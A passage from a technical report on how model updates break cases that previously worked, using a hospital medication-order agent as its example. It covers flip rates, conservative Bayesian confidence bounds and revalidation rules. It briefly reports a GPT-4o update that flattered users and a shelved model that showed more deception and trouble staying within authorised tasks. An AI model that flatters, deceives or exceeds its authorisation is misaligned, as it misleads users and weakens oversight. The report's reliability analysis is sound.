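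Other researchers divide by different totals, so readers need to check the divisor before comparing published flip rates. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 80/9,800, or 0.82%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports negative flips as a share of the new version's errors, which gives 80/150, or 53%. Yan and colleagues add a relative rate, which divides the flips by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Here that number is 9,800 × 1.5% = 147, so the relative rate is 80/147, or 54%.

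The hospital should worry most about critical errors. The old version made none in the 4,600 orders that pharmacists reviewed closely, so any critical error the new version makes on those orders is a negative flip. The new version could make such errors and still have a lower average error rate, since most of the 200 old errors were nuisances.

### Why an update breaks cases that worked

Training aims for a low average error. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual formula for this error does not include the previous version's answers. Training therefore gives a new error on an order that used to work no more weight than an error on any other order.

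Chance also affects which errors a network makes. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If each network is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of test images without improving overall accuracy. Even when they replaced AlexNet, an early design, with a far more accurate network, about 3% of images went from right to wrong.

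Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a small language model. Retraining it with a new random seed left its accuracy on a paraphrase test at 86.03%, but 4.17% of the cases went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT model raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points but introduced new errors in 2.82% of cases, eight times the gain.

### Flips between successive language models

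Sheng and Lu studied newer models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each and all openly available. They compared six pairs of old and new versions on six benchmarks: two of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Five of the pairs are ordinary updates within a model family. They treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. For the five ordinary updates, the table gives the number of negative flips out of the cases that the old version got right:

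| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 365 of 1,245 | 277 of 951 | 234 of 826 | 274 of 999 | 217 of 880 |
| GPQA | 61 of 147 | 40 of 136 | 38 of 126 | 61 of 136 | 60 of 127 |
| GSM8K | 31 of 1,196 | 85 of 1,047 | 132 of 559 | 45 of 1,075 | 32 of 657 |
| MATH | 180 of 3,437 | 228 of 1,139 | 248 of 449 | 152 of 2,510 | 115 of 650 |
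| HumanEval | 15 of 125 | 17 of 86 | 10 of 43 | 12 of 115 | 17 of 67 |
| MBPP | 40 of 296 | 26 of 257 | 17 of 121 | 29 of 248 | 24 of 186 |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, and every one of them included negative flips, at rates from 2.6% to 55%. The highest rate was for Mistral on MATH, where the new version gained 1.8 percentage points overall but failed on more than half of the problems the old one had solved.

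These rates are probably much higher than the hospital would see. On GPQA, the models did barely better than guessing among four options, and a model that guesses again will usually miss a question it once got right by luck. The hospital's agent is right 98% of the time, so fewer of its correct answers are likely to be lucky guesses. The number of negative flips also can't exceed the new version's total errors.

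Sheng and Lu then asked whether software could predict which answers would flip. The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had got right, a flipped answer had lower confidence than an answer that stayed right in 82% to 85% of random pairs. But a deployer can't pick out those questions without marking the answers. On all questions, a flip had lower confidence than a non-flip in only 59% to 63% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

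Other signals compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much the probability of an answer differs between them. Such signals added information most often in programming and on the harder mathematics problems, but the best one varied between updates, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone. The old version's confidence predicted the flips fairly well in multiple choice but hardly at all on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply the questions that had been hard for the old version. No signal worked everywhere, and most need access to a model's internal calculations, which a hospital with a closed model doesn't have.

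A good signal would allow a fallback, in which software sends the riskiest requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests and reported three cases:

| Update and benchmark | Negative flips caught | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

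Sending requests back at random would have caught about 10% of the flips, so the signals did help identify some of them. But only the Gemma update clearly benefited, and its gain was about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

The hospital's table shows why a fallback can fail. Suppose a signal picks out the 1,000 orders where the two versions differ most, and these include 30% of the negative flips and 30% of the positive ones. Using the old version for these orders removes 24 new errors but restores 39 old ones, so the total rises from 150 to 165. A useful signal has to separate new errors from fixes, not just detect changes. The hospital would also have to pay for both versions, and the fallback would stop working when the provider retired the old one.

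### Real changes and chance

Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version, with randomness switched off. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times with randomness on, and compared the shares of right answers. The comparison uses the reliable change index, which psychologists developed to judge whether a patient has really improved:

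index = (new share right − old share right) / standard error of the difference

Cacioli counts a change as real if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the change had to be at least two answers in ten.

Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and worse on 254 by this measure, while overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points. For the Llama update, which gained 1.6 points, the paper contains two conflicting totals for changed questions, 426 and 591. Under either total, improvements only modestly outnumber losses. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, though each improved in the other three subjects tested.

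The threshold is too low for some questions. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels as a check, Qwen's losses did not exceed what shuffling could produce. But the shuffling seems to have changed only the direction of each shift, not its size, so it is a poor test for noise. The sizes of the shifts are better evidence, because half of Qwen's changed questions shifted by at least nine answers in ten, which random sampling can't plausibly explain.

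In Cacioli's results for the Llama update, comparing single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Both kinds of mistake could have affected the hospital's count of 80 negative flips. Suppose the old version gets a certain order right 95% of the time and the new one only 70%. If each version is run once, there is a 67% chance (0.95 × 0.70) that both answers are right, so the pharmacists would probably see no flip.

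### Changes between Claude versions

An update can also break the software around a model by changing the form of its answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They entered each prompt by hand in Anthropic's web interface, three to five times per model.

Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed stable. Output changed most on tasks involving JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. If the hospital's record system expects a plain "pass" or "flag", a correct decision wrapped in extra information could still stop an order.

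The test is too small to give error rates. It also mixes version updates with moves between model sizes, such as from Haiku to Opus, which are changes of product. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a safety check the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary randomness could also explain it.

### Two OpenAI releases

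In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and went back to an earlier version.

OpenAI explained the failure in a review published on 2 May 2025. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that limited flattery. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The update improved the measured averages but made the model more flattering, which those averages didn't capture. In the hospital, a similar update might make the agent more willing to accept a dose because the doctor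 sounds sure of it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026).

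The 2026 decision suggests that a provider's tests can catch a serious decline in general behaviour. They are much less likely to catch 80 new errors in one hospital's medication orders, because the provider doesn't have those orders.

### Every copy changes on the same day

If the hospital switches all its orders to the new version at once, it should expect about 37 new errors in the first fortnight, given 4,600 orders and a negative flip rate of 0.8%. If it instead had ten human checkers and replaced one with a person who made new errors at the same rate, it would expect about four, because the other nine would work as before.

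The closest match in a workforce is a faulty procedure that managers issue to everybody at once, so that ten operators might make the same mistake on the same day. But the procedure affects only the task it covers, and an experienced operator may notice that it contradicts earlier practice. A model update can change the answer to any order, and no copy of the old version remains in use for comparison.

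A second copy of the new version is a poor check on the first because both tend to fail on the same orders. By contrast, if two people each miss 1 in 100 dangerous orders and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same order only once in 10,000.

A bad update is easier to undo when every copy of a model changes at once. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of users in about a day, whereas no employer can return ten people to the skills they had last month. A deployer can also make the change somewhat more gradual, as it would be in a workforce, by sending a tenth of its orders to the new version at first, as long as the provider still offers the old one.

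### What users know about the old version

People who work with a model learn where it fails. After a year, a pharmacist supervising an AI agent may know that it often gets newborns' doses wrong, and so check those orders closely and only glance at the rest. An update can make this knowledge out of date.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version makes 200 errors, all in the kinds of order that the pharmacist watches, and that the pharmacist catches 80% of them. The other 40 reach patients. After the update, 70 of the 200 errors remain, and 14 of those reach patients. The update also adds 80 new errors in orders that the pharmacist trusts. If the pharmacist catches only 10% of these, 72 reach patients. The agent's errors have fallen from 200 to 150, but the number that reach patients has risen from 40 to 86.

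Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in an online game. Paid participants judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

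Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. When the update made no new kinds of error, for example by failing only on small blue squares, the teams did better. When it failed on objects where players had learned to trust the AI, the teams did worse than teams with no update, even though the AI was now more accurate. Scores recovered as players learned the new pattern of errors. Recovery might take longer in a hospital, because players saw the result after every decision, while a pharmacist may never learn of a missed error.

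Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version still gets right. For the hospital it is 9,720/9,800, or 99.2%. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility was between 40% and 76%, although every model got better at ranking cases by risk. These are extreme updates, since 200 examples is very few, but they show that a new version can predict better overall and still get many cases wrong that the old version got right.

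Users can have difficulty noticing an update even when it affects their behaviour and performance. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) found this in an online experiment and a diary study of updates to facial recognition software that helps people identify subjects of historical photographs. An update can also change the reasons a model gives for its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, ran randomised experiments on how such changes affect users' trust and satisfaction.

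Even a change from one wrong answer to another can matter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that users develop ways of coping with a model's usual mistakes, so an update should keep those mistakes consistent if it can't correct them. In the hospital's table, both versions got 70 orders wrong. Suppose the old version flagged one of these for the wrong reason, so the pharmacist looked at it and found the real problem. If the new version passes the order, a harmless error becomes dangerous, and the negative flip rate doesn't include it.

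### Training methods that reduce new errors

A provider can reduce negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. Plain distillation also copies the old version's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which gives extra weight to examples that the old version got right. In their main tests, imitation counted six times as much on those examples as on the others.

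They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Averaging reduces the random variation from individual training runs, so two ensembles differ less than two single networks do, even though neither ensemble learns from the other. However, an ensemble of 16 networks needs about 16 times as much computing per answer as a single network.

Echterhoff and colleagues' method for language models adds a small set of weights, called an adapter. During training, the adapter learns from the new version wherever it predicts the next word or part of a word correctly, and from the old version wherever it predicts incorrectly. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) present a method for image models that have to learn new categories. It keeps the old categories well separated from the new ones, and learns from both the old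 model and an ordinary new one.

The table compares each method with an ordinary update. Flip rates are shares of all test cases:

| Method and update | Negative flips | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, same image network retrained | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Focal distillation, larger network and more training data | 3.56% → 2.44% | 23.81% → 27.90% |
| Ensemble of 16 image networks | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% |
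| Ricci and colleagues, version with fewest flips | 9.15% → 6.02% | 32.88% → 34.12% |
| Ricci and colleagues, version with fewest errors | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% |
| Adapter, Llama 1 to 2, everyday reasoning | 10.27% → 6.10% | 27.09% → 20.47% |
| Adapter, Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.01% → 1.97% | 69.98% → 73.01% |

How these methods affect accuracy depends on how much better the new version is. When old and new are about equally good, the methods remove many flips and may also improve accuracy. The ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the adapter added another 6.6, perhaps because it combined knowledge from both versions. Xie and colleagues also found that distillation raised BERT's average accuracy while cutting flips by about a third. But when the new version is much better, imitating the old one reduces its accuracy. Phi 1 solved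 only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve, and the adapter lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely reduced flips.

Bansal and colleagues added an adjustable penalty for new errors to the training formula, which lets the developer balance compatibility against performance. In their tests, a small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a large one noticeably reduced performance. For medication orders, a provider might reasonably accept a slightly higher average error rate to avoid new critical errors. However, none of these methods removed every flip. They also require access to the weights, so a hospital that uses a closed model can't apply them.

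## How much evidence from the old version supports the new one

The hospital's agent has handled 4,600 test orders without a critical error when the provider releases a new model version. If none of that evidence counts for the new version, the hospital has to repeat the whole test at every update. Counting all of it would let the hospital switch without testing, even though updates break cases that used to work.

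IEC 61508 counts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this may be too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do, so the old evidence is only slightly less relevant to the new version. How much less depends largely on the confidence in improvement, the assessor's probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

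### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible error rate, called a prior, and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that a version makes a critical error in 1 order in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it makes one in 100. A version with the lower rate gets through 100 orders without a critical error 99% of the time, and one with the higher rate does so 37% of the time. After 100 clean orders, the probability of the higher rate is therefore:

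(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.04

A real version could have any failure rate from 0 to 1. Assessors seldom have evidence for assigning a probability to every rate in that range, so they often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When a test finds no failures, their conclusion can depend heavily on which curve they chose.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this problem. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced the method. It starts from the idea that nobody can be certain of a safety claim. The assessor makes only the statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000", then calculates the result for every prior that fits those statements and keeps the worst one.

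Suppose the hospital's target is a critical-error rate of 1 in 1,000. The worst prior that fits the assessor's statement has only two possible rates. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because testing has most difficulty exposing a version that only just misses the target. After n clean orders, the lowest possible confidence that the version meets the target is:

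confidence = q(1 − g)^n / [q(1 − g)^n + (1 − q)(1 − t)^n]

Here q is the assessor's starting confidence (0.9) that the error rate is no higher than the stricter rate g (0.0001), and t is the target (0.001). After 1,000 clean orders, confidence that the error rate meets the target rises from 90% to 95.7%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general form of this result, which also allows for failures during the test.

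Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior depends on the question. Suppose the hospital asks instead how likely the agent is to make a critical error on the next order. After 100 clean orders, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at an error rate of about 1 in 100. A higher rate would do more harm, but the clean orders would make it less likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another will give a result that is too optimistic.

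### A new version that is probably no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended CBI to an old system and its replacement. In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's pfd, p, exactly and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If it is no worse, its pfd is at most p. If it is worse, nothing limits how bad it could be, so in the worst case it fails every time. The expected pfd of the new system can therefore be as high as:

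c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is 0.1009, or about one order in ten.

The assessor's two statements allow a 10% chance that the update gets every order dangerously wrong, though nobody at the hospital would believe that. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) recommends adding a "backup" claim, which limits the failure rate if the main claim is wrong. If the hospital could be sure that even a bad update makes critical errors in at most 1 order in 100, the expected rate would be at most 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019. Passing a few tests has a similar effect, since a version that always fails cannot pass even one.

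In practice, the hospital doesn't know the old version's exact rate, but it has 99% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001. (This figure comes from a classical test and is not strictly the assessor's own probability, but an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely would also arrive at 99%.) If the old version's rate is above 0.001, the new version could be no worse and still exceed 0.001. In the worst case, the hospital must therefore subtract the 1% doubt about the old version from its 90% confidence that the new one is no worse, which leaves it only 89% sure that the new version's rate is at most 0.001.

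From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculate how high the expected pfd of the new version could be. The values for c = 0.99 with no tests follow from their formula:

| Clean orders on the new version | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

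With c = 0.9, ten clean orders reduce the bound from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 195. An assessor who ignored the old version and treated all error rates as equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 12 after the same ten orders. After 1,000 clean orders, that assessor would expect about 1 in 1,000, which matches the bound in the table. The comparison slightly favours this assessor, because treating all rates as equally likely is not a worst-case assumption. Even so, the old evidence helps most in the first days after an update.

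The bound never falls below 0.001, however many clean orders the new version handles, because both rates could be exactly 0.001 and still fit the claims that the old rate is "at most 0.001" and the new one is "no worse". To bring the bound below 0.001, the assessor has to claim more about the old version. For example, if the assessor also gives a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, the bound with c = 0.9 falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 clean tests. That claim may be reasonable for a reactor shutdown system simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model that picks its words partly by chance.

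### Why the old version's record is an optimistic starting point

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use everything the hospital believes about the old version's error rate as the prior for the new version, and then add the new test results. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse might consider this method cautious, since it gives the new version no credit for being better.

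Suppose again that the old version's error rate has a 90% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 100. If the assessor uses these probabilities for the new version, 1,000 clean orders practically rule out the higher rate, because a version that bad would pass that test only about once in 23,000 attempts. The expected rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

But suppose that, if the old version was bad, the update improved its rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The remaining errors are then harder to find, because a version with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the test 37% of the time. After 1,000 clean orders, there is still a 4.3% probability that the new version has this rate. The expected rate is then 0.00014, about 40% higher than the assessor calculated.

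Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst case for a smooth prior with an average of about 0.001, assuming certain improvement. The middle column below gives the result of using the old version's distribution directly:

| Clean tests | Old distribution as the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

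The mistake is small for a test of 1,000 orders, but it can make the assessor's figure too low by a factor of three for systems with very long clean records. For the hospital, doubt about the improvement matters more. With the same prior and c = 0.9, the bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.00065.

### When more old evidence lowers confidence

Zhao and colleagues asked how far a new version of a self-driving car must drive before a company can be 95% confident that it causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. In their example, the company is already 90% sure before road testing that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the old version then drives 69 million miles without a fatality. That is just enough to support the claim for the old version. The distance that the new version must drive without a fatality depends on the confidence in improvement:

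| Confidence in improvement | Miles needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The company had strong reasons to trust the old version before it had driven any miles, such as checks of the car's safety systems. In this calculation, the company's only reason to trust the new version is the comparison with the old one. If those checks also cover the new version, the company would do better to say so and assess that version directly.

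The same formula has a stranger consequence. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that the old version's critical-error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The worst prior for the target of 1 in 1,000 then has three parts:

| Starting probability | Old version's rate | New version's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
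| 10% | Zero | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

Before any tests, the hospital can be 80% confident that the new version meets the target. After the old version handles 4,600 orders without a critical error, this confidence rises to 83%, because the results almost rule out the second row. But if the old version had handled 46,000 orders without a critical error, confidence in the new version would fall to 7%. Such a long clean run is unlikely even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it suggests that the old version is perfect. Under this prior, the new version misses the target whenever the old one is perfect.

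No sensible assessor would accept that conclusion. Being "90% sure that the new version is no worse" is an overall figure, so the remaining 10% of doubt could all apply to the case where the old version is excellent.

### Improvement whatever the old error rate

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the problem with a stronger condition called unconditional improvement. The assessor must have the same confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true rate is. A long clean record for the old version then cannot count against the new one.

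They worked out what happens as the old version's clean record grows without limit. The record eventually shows that the old version is at least as good as the stricter rate g. The new version is then also that good with probability c, and in the worst case it otherwise just misses the target. The confidence in the new version follows the same formula as before, with c in place of q:

confidence = c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − t)^n]

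Only clean tests of the new version count towards n. The old record can therefore raise the starting confidence as far as c and no further. With g = 0.0001 and t = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Confidence in improvement (c) | Before testing the new version | After 1,000 clean orders | Clean orders needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | About 5,100 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 91% | About 3,560 |
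| 0.9 | 90% | 95.7% | About 2,660 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 98% | About 1,830 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.6% | 0 |

A hospital with no record from the old version needs about 4,600 clean orders for 99% confidence. With the old record, it needs a little over 1,900 fewer at c = 0.9, but no fewer at c = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the 4,600 figure comes from a classical test.

These savings are also the most the hospital could get, because reaching them would take an unlimited record of the old version, and the hospital has only 4,600 clean orders. It would need about 46,000 clean orders to be 99% confident, from testing alone, that the old version's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

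### Which changes meet the condition

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that a change is an improvement, and not all of them support the stronger condition. Applied to the medication-order agent, the main ones are:

| Change | Improvement whatever the old rate? |
|---|---|
| The provider builds a replacement with better methods | No, because the old version may have been an unusually good product of the older methods |
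| The provider corrects a known fault and changes nothing else | Usually, though corrections sometimes introduce new faults |
| The hospital adds an independent check that blocks excessive doses | Almost certainly, unless the check itself causes harm |
| The hospital tests the agent on extra difficult orders, then uses it on the normal mix | Yes, if the agent really does fail more often on those orders |
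| The hospital moves the same agent to a ward with easier orders | No, because the agent may handle the new orders worse than expected |

The added check cannot raise the failure rate, whatever that rate was, if the agent still reviews every order and the check can only block orders the agent passes. Any dangerous order that gets through now would also have got through before.

A retrained model comes with no such guarantee. Its provider may have corrected known faults, but retraining also causes negative flips and may introduce more critical errors than it fixes. This case is much closer to the first row of the table than to the second, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the stronger condition for a new model version.

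As for the last row, Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the unit.

### A better model behind the same safety check

A check that was effective with one model version may be less effective with the next. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network controller. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance to obstacles with a laser sensor and braked if a crash was close.

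The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and ran each saved version through 2,400 simulated trips, with different routes and different numbers of cars and pedestrians. They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed it with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds, to see whether braking would have prevented the crash.

The fifth controller was safer than the second when each drove alone, but in all four traffic conditions the car crashed more often with the fifth controller once the monitor was active. The difference was greatest with twice the usual number of vehicles:

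| | Second controller | Fifth controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across all four conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

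The experiment proves that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The cars were far from roadworthy: even the best controller crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues also saved all five controllers from a single training run, and in their set-up the monitor could not cause crashes, although sudden braking can on a real road.

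The hospital could face the same problem with its dose check. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old version passes 100 dangerous orders in a million, mostly simple overdoses, and the check blocks 90 of them. The new version passes only 60, but these are mostly harmful drug combinations, and the check blocks only 30. The number of dangerous orders that get through rises from 10 to 30. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to retest the whole system whenever the machine-learning part changes. The hospital would therefore need to test the new version together with the dose check, even if the new version does well on its own.

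### Giving old tests less weight

Statisticians have a simpler way to reuse old data, called a power prior. The assessor chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the probability of the old results to that power. For a clean test this gives:

((1 − p)^4,600)^w = (1 − p)^(4,600 × w)

The old test then counts as 4,600 × w orders. With a weight of 0.5 it counts as 2,300, so the hospital needs about 2,300 clean orders on the new version to get back to 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a weight of 0.9 it needs only about 460.

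The method is easy to explain and calculate, but it treats the old test as a shorter test of the new version and doesn't account for the possibility that the new version is much worse. With a weight of 0.9, the hospital would have 99% confidence in a rate of about 1 in 900 before testing the new version on a single order. If the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the update made the agent worse, it cannot reasonably be 99% confident in that rate.

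CBI can also expose such hidden optimism. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds will sometimes be too cautious to use directly, and suggest calculating what an assessor would have to believe for CBI to give the same answer as a more optimistic method. Under unconditional improvement, confidence before any new tests cannot exceed the confidence in improvement. To use the weight of 0.9, the hospital would therefore have to justify a confidence in improvement of at least 0.99.

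### Doubts about independent tests

All these calculations assume that the test results are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. In their examples, the assessor believes there is a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. As failure-free results accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero.

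A simplified example with the earlier figures shows why. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new version's critical-error rate is 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. In half of the cases with the higher rate, the test is also faulty. Every result repeats the first, perhaps because the pharmacists share a blind spot, so the test almost always finds no critical errors. Confidence that the version meets the target peaks at about 93% after roughly 2,000 clean orders, then falls to 15% by 46,000. Even a good version would be unlikely to handle that many orders without a critical error, so a faulty test has become the more likely explanation for the clean results.

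The effect at the hospital's scale is smaller but still matters. After 1,000 clean orders, confidence is 92% in this example, compared with 95.7% if the tests were known to be independent. More orders of the same kind, checked by the same pharmacists, would barely raise that confidence. The hospital would gain more from finding out whether its pharmacists would notice a critical error.

### Where the confidence in improvement comes from

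The results depend heavily on c, and there is little evidence for choosing its value. In 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on such a belief. For a correction to ordinary software, they suggested 0.5 as a cautious value, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. But with c = 0.5, even an unlimited old record would not shorten the hospital's new test.

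A provider's release history might support a higher figure. Salako and colleagues argue that confidence in a correction should depend on how often similar corrections have made a system less reliable. Suppose a provider has released ten updates and none made the agent worse. If each update had a 74% chance of being no worse, ten such updates in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record supports a c of only about 0.74 at 95% confidence. It would take 29 such updates in a row to support 0.9, and 299 to support 0.99. Providers also change their training methods between releases, so the older updates may not be a good guide to the next one.

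The history would also have to include critical error rates. To know whether an update made critical errors more common, the hospital would need thousands of closely reviewed orders for each version. Published results mostly cover average accuracy on general benchmarks. For example, the 29 gains in Sheng and Lu's 30 ordinary comparisons do not justify a c of 0.97 for critical errors, because they came from only five updates and none measured medication safety.

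Confidence above 0.9 that a retrained model has improved would therefore be hard to defend, and a lower value may be better justified. The hospital should plan for a new critical-error test almost as long as the first. The old evidence is more useful for deciding whether the new version is safe enough to start on a small share of orders while that test continues.

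## When existing rules require a changed system to be validated again

A hospital that moves its medication-order agent to a new model version has good statistical reasons to repeat most of its critical-error test, but existing rules may not require it to. Reactor operators must requalify on a fixed schedule even if nothing about them has changed. Rules for software mostly require revalidation after a change, which means testing again whether the system still meets its requirements. They differ in how large the change must be.

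Three changes to the agent help to compare the rules:

- Edited instruction: the hospital adds a line asking the agent for shorter explanations.
- New serving system: the provider moves the same weights to servers with a different type of chip and tells nobody.
- New model version: the hospital switches to the provider's next release.

### Any change restarts the count

IEC 61508 lets engineers rely on the operating history of a component that is "proven in use", but only for one specific configuration. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar clause that requires engineers to analyse any change made to the component after its operating history was collected.

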